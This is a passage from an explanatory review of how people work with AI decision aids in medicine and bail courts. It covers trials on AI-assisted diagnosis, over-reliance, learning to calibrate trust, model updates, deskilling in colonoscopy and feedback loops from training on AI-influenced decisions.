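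PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and they could see some of its assessments before choosing. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could not adjust for reasons that were not recorded. The published results also lack data on interval cancers, which would show how many cancers each group missed.

Neither study let the machine decide alone, so both compare the new arrangement only with two unaided radiologists. The results are evidence of augmentation, but neither study measured whether the radiologists in these programmes add anything to what the machine could do by itself.

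### Faster diagnoses that are no more accurate

In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. They published the results as a preprint in 2026, before peer review. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Only about a quarter were rheumatology specialists. Half could use the system. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced by the website Syfrah, the other half could use any resource except language models.

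All the doctors first gave a diagnosis without help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives their accuracy at that stage, and MedPage Today gives the other figures.

| | Doctors with Prof. Valmed | Doctors with usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% | |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
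| Right diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |

Using the system improved the doctors' first guesses, but looking things up in the usual way improved them just as much. Without that comparison group, the 11-point gain would have seemed to come from the system. However, doctors who used the system needed less than half the time.

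This study is one of the few here that measured the system's accuracy on its own, and the doctors who used the system were exactly as accurate as it was. They did not achieve complementarity, and they may have just adopted its answers. An exploratory analysis suggested substantial over-reliance. With the system's help, the doctors' average confidence in their diagnoses rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they became more overconfident.

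The main weakness is that the trial used only three diseases, so the system's success or failure on one of them can change its apparent accuracy by a third. The number of doctors was also modest. Each group gave about 120 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 12 percentage points in either direction, and a useful gain can't be ruled out. Although the doctors were professionals using a certified product, their answers didn't affect any patient's care.

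A related trial found the opposite. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), medical students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287. The students may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, while the doctors saved time by not checking, but this is only a guess because the two trials differed in participants and systems. A trial that fixed the time per case would test it.

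ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) reports on a large randomised trial in which family doctors used a generative AI tool during real consultations. The tool improved the doctors' diagnostic assessments and treatment plans, but the researchers found no short-term improvement in patients' health. Many patients would recover whatever their family doctor decided, so any effect on their health may be small or slow to appear.

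### Where the machine-alone figure is missing

Field studies seldom provide all three of the scores needed to judge complementarity.

| Study | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin bail trial | Only the difference from the team | Upper and lower limits | Only the difference from the person alone |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Not measured | Estimated by extrapolation | Measured |
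| Child-abuse hotline | Period before the tool | No direct test | Measured, for investigated families |
| MASAI | Two radiologists | Not tested | Measured |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, not randomised | Not tested | Measured |
| ALLIANCE | Measured, with usual resources | Measured on three cases | Measured |

The gap is partly due to legal and ethical limits. A county can't jail people based only on an algorithm's recommendation just to complete an experiment, and a clinic needs strong evidence before it lets a machine clear mammograms alone. But researchers can often run the machine on the same cases in the background, as ALLIANCE did. This takes little extra work where the true outcome of every case eventually becomes known. In the courts, selective labels would still be a problem, because researchers can only observe how defendants behave on release if they are released.

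### Hidden information, blame and discretion

The usual argument for letting professionals override a machine is that they have information it lacks. The mid-Atlantic judges had a written report with many details that the risk score left out, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and warnings from the officer who had prepared the report. The judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, so Angelova and colleagues could see much of what the judges saw.

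They built a second algorithm that imitated each judge's decisions using only the information available to the original algorithm. The better-performing judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they got something useful from information the algorithm lacked. The rest did worse than their imitations, giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, and too little to the officer's warnings. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

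The "better-performing" group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it may include some who probably did worse. The contrast between the groups is still informative. In Amin and colleagues' terms, most of these judges seem to have lost more by misusing the extra information than they gained from having it. If a deferral system sent cases to judges because judges know more than the algorithm, deferring would help or hurt depending on which judge was on duty.

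Professionals also have to answer for their mistakes, which laboratory participants seldom do. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if that person reoffends.

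For example, suppose a judge treats a wrongful release as nine times as bad as a wrongful detention, partly because of the headlines. She will detain anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a lenient recommendation protects her from enough blame to lower that ratio to four, she will detain only those above 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk then goes free because of the recommendation, although it has not changed her estimate of his risk. Most of the response models described earlier would treat this as trust in the machine's prediction, and would wrongly predict that she would also rely on it when no one could blame her.

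Blame can also push judges towards following a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The algorithm and the kind of defendant were the same throughout, so a model of judges' responses fitted in an ordinary month would have been temporarily inaccurate around the election.

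Workplaces differ in how much freedom they give people to ignore a recommendation. The bail judges could ignore the algorithm without asking anyone, some of the hotline screeners needed a supervisor's approval to do so, and the German radiologists could choose not to open the software. An experiment that shows every participant a recommendation measures how people respond once they have seen it. It misses people who would never have looked, and at work these may be the people who disagree with the algorithm most.

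## How people's judgement changes with repeated use

The judges facing re-election briefly changed how they used a recommendation, then went back to normal. Working with a machine for months might change people more lastingly, but the fixed-human assumption rules this out.

### Learning when to trust the machine

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn that a machine's stated confidence is misleading. The 200 online participants each played 50 rounds. In each round, they watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the machine had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the machine was right and immediately saw whether their judgement was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, and the researchers had set the machine to be "right" half of the time, so only its stated confidence could help participants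 judge.

Each participant worked with one of four machines. The typical confidence levels in the table are calculated from the researchers' settings.

| Machine | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
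| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within minutes, but they found the reversed machine much harder. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was right in 60% or less of the last 20 rounds as a non-learner. This group included 44% of the people with the reversed machine and less than 15% of the others. The non-learners with the reversed machine mostly ended up ignoring its confidence instead of trusting it less when it was more confident.

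The response models for single decisions have no place for such learning, so Li and Steyvers fitted one that changes after every round. Let c be the machine's stated confidence and v the person's belief that the machine is right. Then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)),

where b is her general trust in the machine and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. Let g be 1 if the machine turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. After each round, b changes by α_b · (g − v), and w changes by α_w · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c)). The learning rates α_b and α_w can differ between rounds in which the machine was right and rounds in which it was wrong.

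On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 80% to mean about 83%. If the overconfident machine states 80% and is wrong, the average learning rates for its errors (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w) lower b to 0.22 and w to 0.63, and a person would take the next 80% to mean only 75%. By the last round, b had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident machine and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one.

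These machines were easier to learn than most real ones. Under the researchers' settings, even the standard machine was right more than 99% of the time when it stated 70% confidence, and a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the rounds correctly. Participants only had to find the confidence level that separated right answers from wrong ones. If a doctor's machine is right in 60% of the cases where it states 70% confidence, the pattern is much harder to detect, and she would probably need far more than 50 cases to learn it.

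### When patients' outcomes contradict the machine

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians learned much less. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was useless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

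| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

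In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and rated it as more effective for them. They also rated the useless drug almost as highly as the effective one. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group are close to 70 in both columns, and 70% of treated patients recovered in both experiments. The physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway. In the second experiment they left only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few untreated cases for comparison.

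In the first experiment, the physicians' choices also made the AI system's classification look right. They gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would recover, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who compared these rates without accounting for who had received the drug would conclude that the system had classified the patients well.

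It isn't clear that the physicians were wrong to trust the classification. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance alone would typically make the two recovery rates differ by about 14 percentage points, so a physician who began with good reason to trust the system had little reason to stop. Nobody told the physicians whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether the physicians were biased or were sensibly deferring to a system in an unfamiliar field. But such deference doesn't justify their rating of the useless drug. Across both groups, a physician would have seen treated and untreated patients recover about equally often, give or take 12 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of 47 or 68.

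The experiments also had no group that worked without the classification and no group that received it from a person, so they don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. Lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers made similar mistakes with a classification system.

Better feedback seems to be an important reason the people watching dots learned when the physicians didn't. Expertise can't explain the difference, since the physicians had more of it. The dot-watchers found out in every round whether the machine was right, whatever they had answered. The physicians had to work this out by comparing recovery rates with and without the drug in each group, and they never saw what would have happened to a patient under the other choice. The dot-watchers also knew that the machine could be wrong, because their task was to say when it was. An experiment could test these explanations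 by showing physicians a running count of recoveries in all four combinations of group and treatment.

Most professionals are closer to the physicians' position. A bail judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, and a radiologist may wait months to hear about a cancer she missed. People may still learn from experience what a tool's messages mean. The clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed to cope better when a score was withheld, although Jabbour and colleagues did not follow anyone over time.

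### When the machine changes

When a developer updates a machine, what people have learned about it may no longer be true. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make the team less accurate even when it makes the machine more accurate, because the new machine makes errors where users have learned to trust the old one.

Suppose half of a radiologist's X-rays are standard ones and half come from a portable bedside machine. Without AI help, she is right on 80% of each kind. She has learned to follow an AI classifier on standard X-rays and to ignore it on bedside ones.

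| | Standard X-rays | Bedside X-rays | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier alone | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Team with old classifier | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| New classifier alone | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Team with new classifier, old habits | 85% | 80% | 82.5% |

When the classifier improves by ten points, the team gets five points worse because the radiologist hasn't adapted. A developer who assumed that she would adapt at once, like a perfectly rational user, would forecast 90% for the team.

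Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* if it fits users' earlier experience. One way to measure this is to take the cases the old machine got right and count how many the new one also gets right. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that standard training methods do not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. In simple form, the developer minimises

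ordinary loss + λ · (loss on cases the old machine got right).

A larger λ makes the new machine keep more of the old one's correct answers, but usually makes it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user and reports a better trade-off on average, though the gain varied widely. Such a penalty makes sense if users learn slowly. If they learn as fast as the participants in the dot-watching study, it may be better to accept a few days of worse performance to get a more accurate machine, and to tell users where the new version fails.

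Deferral partly avoids this problem. If the radiologist never sees the classifier's predictions, she doesn't form habits of trust that she has to unlearn when the classifier is updated. But an update still changes which cases the rejector should send her, so it changes the mix of cases she works on.

### Losing skill

People have worried since at least 1983 that automation erodes the skills they need when it fails. That year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that operators of automated industrial plants get little practice in manual control, yet have to take over when something unusual happens. Deferral deliberately creates a similar situation by leaving routine cases to the machine.

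Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. As part of a randomised trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

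The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, the rate was 28.4% in 795 examinations. In roughly three months afterwards, it was 22.4% in 648 examinations done without the software. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

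Every examination in the "before" group took place earlier than every one in the "after" group, so the randomised dates don't prevent other changes over time from affecting this comparison. The study also had no comparison centres without the software. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and they didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

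The detection rate in examinations *with* the software was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about 8 points on average, so if the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of the loss. The low rate suggests that the patients had changed, or that the doctors were searching less carefully even with the software on.

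Budzyń and colleagues offer another interpretation. The software appears to add 2.9 points when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 when compared with the doctors' work before it arrived. If using the software makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that alternates between aided and unaided work will overstate the benefit.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive when they worked without it, in which case "deskilling" is the wrong word. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Rogelberg (2025), in *Fortune*, reported that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected over-reliance as part of the cause. If the problem is attention, a reminder to search carefully might fix it, without the practice needed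 to rebuild lost skill.

The missed growths may also have been mostly minor. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the software arrived as before, and slightly more cancers, though both were too rare for a precise comparison. Other gastroenterologists, including Levartovsky and Kopylov, responded in letters to the journal. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which different groups of doctors would start and stop using the software at different times.

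### Training on decisions the machine has influenced

If a hospital trains its next AI system on its doctors' diagnoses, any change in how the doctors diagnose will affect that system too. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) modelled this loop in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. It matters most where establishing the correct diagnosis is too expensive, so the hospital uses the doctors' diagnoses instead.

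In each round of the loop, the hospital installs a machine whose answers have an average quality u, measured against the truth. Doctors see its answers and make their own decisions, with average quality D(u). The hospital records these decisions as if they were correct and trains a new machine to imitate them. If the imitation is perfect, the new machine has quality D(u), and the next round starts with that machine.

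Sühr and colleagues call D the *collaborative characteristic function*. A *stable point* is a quality level u that doesn't change from round to round, so D(u) = u. Suppose D(u) = 43 + 0.5u, in percentage points. A machine that is right 70% of the time leads to decisions that are right 78% of the time, and later rounds give 82%, 84% and 85%, approaching a stable point at 86%. A machine that starts at 90% falls to 88%, then 87%, approaching the same stable point.

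A stable point is good if it is close to the truth, but the hospital can't tell whether it has reached a good one. It tests each new machine against the doctors' diagnoses, and in the example the two agree perfectly in every round, whether quality is rising or falling. When D has several stable points, the quality of the first machine can determine whether the hospital ends up at a good one.

At a stable point, the team is only as good as the machine, so it no longer achieves complementarity. This need not be a failure, since the machine may have learned what the doctors know. But it can learn only what its inputs allow. A doctor who uses a patient's temperature will keep making better decisions than a machine that does not receive it as an input, so the perfect imitation in the model is impossible in that case.

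To estimate D for a real task, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people to solve packing puzzles. Participants tried to pack the most valuable set they could under a weight limit, from 18 items with different weights and values. A computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score every solution as a share of the highest possible value. Participants without help scored 90.9% on average. Others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose own solutions scored between 72% and 92%.

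People scored higher than the weaker models whose suggestions they saw, but their advantage shrank as the models improved. They scored 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest, which was only half a point above the strongest model's own score. Sühr and colleagues therefore put the stable point at about 92%, roughly one point better than people without help. It could have been higher, because people sometimes submitted their own solution even though the screen showed that the model's was worth more. In a separate test without suggestions, the size of the bonus made no difference to people's scores.

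The experiment didn't test the loop in which a model learns from decisions that an earlier one influenced. The researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers. Packing puzzles are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can compare two solutions by their values. When checking is harder, D(u) may be below u. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw Claude Sonnet's three best answers were less accurate than Sonnet itself. Training the next model on those raters' answers would teach it to be less accurate.

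Deferral changes the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. A person who sees no prediction can't copy one, so her answers are better training data than an assisted person's. However, she answers only the cases that the rejector sends her. If the hospital uses the machine's decisions as labels for the other cases, it will train the machine on its own mistakes in cases that nobody checks.

### What a deferral system has to re-estimate

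After an update, a hospital can re-estimate the machine's accuracy in an afternoon by running the new version on stored cases with known outcomes. To re-estimate the person's accuracy, it has to collect new judgements made with the current system and compare them with results the machine hasn't influenced, such as biopsies or diagnoses by experts who haven't seen its output.

The hospital also needs her judgements on cases that the rejector would normally leave to the machine. Otherwise it can't tell whether she has become better or worse at them, and the rejector may keep sending cases to the wrong decision-maker. Giving her a small random share of these cases would supply this information. It might also help her keep her skill, although none of these studies tested that.

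How often to repeat the estimate depends on how far she outperforms the machine and how fast she might change. If the whole fall in the Polish study were real and steady, it would be about two points a month. At that rate, the ten-point margin in the earlier two-group example would disappear in five months, and a two-point margin in one month. This is only a rough guide, because a detection rate isn't the same as accuracy. The hospital should make a new estimate at once after an update, a new display or a large change in the mix of cases. If people see the machine's output, the hospital should also keep their first cases after the change separate, because the people may still be learning. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 examinations at each centre for this reason.

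Few hospitals have enough cases to track each doctor's accuracy. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 42 examinations each in the three months before the software arrived, so each doctor's detection rate had a standard error of about 7 points, more than the fall the study reported. Using a longer period makes the estimate more precise but more out of date. If a doctor's accuracy drops by two points a month, her average over the past year will be about 12 points above her current accuracy. Pooling doctors' results gives a faster answer, but it will miss a doctor who is getting worse while her colleagues stay the same. If a doctor is only a few points more accurate than the software, a hospital probably can't measure her accuracy often enough to know that deferring to her still helps.
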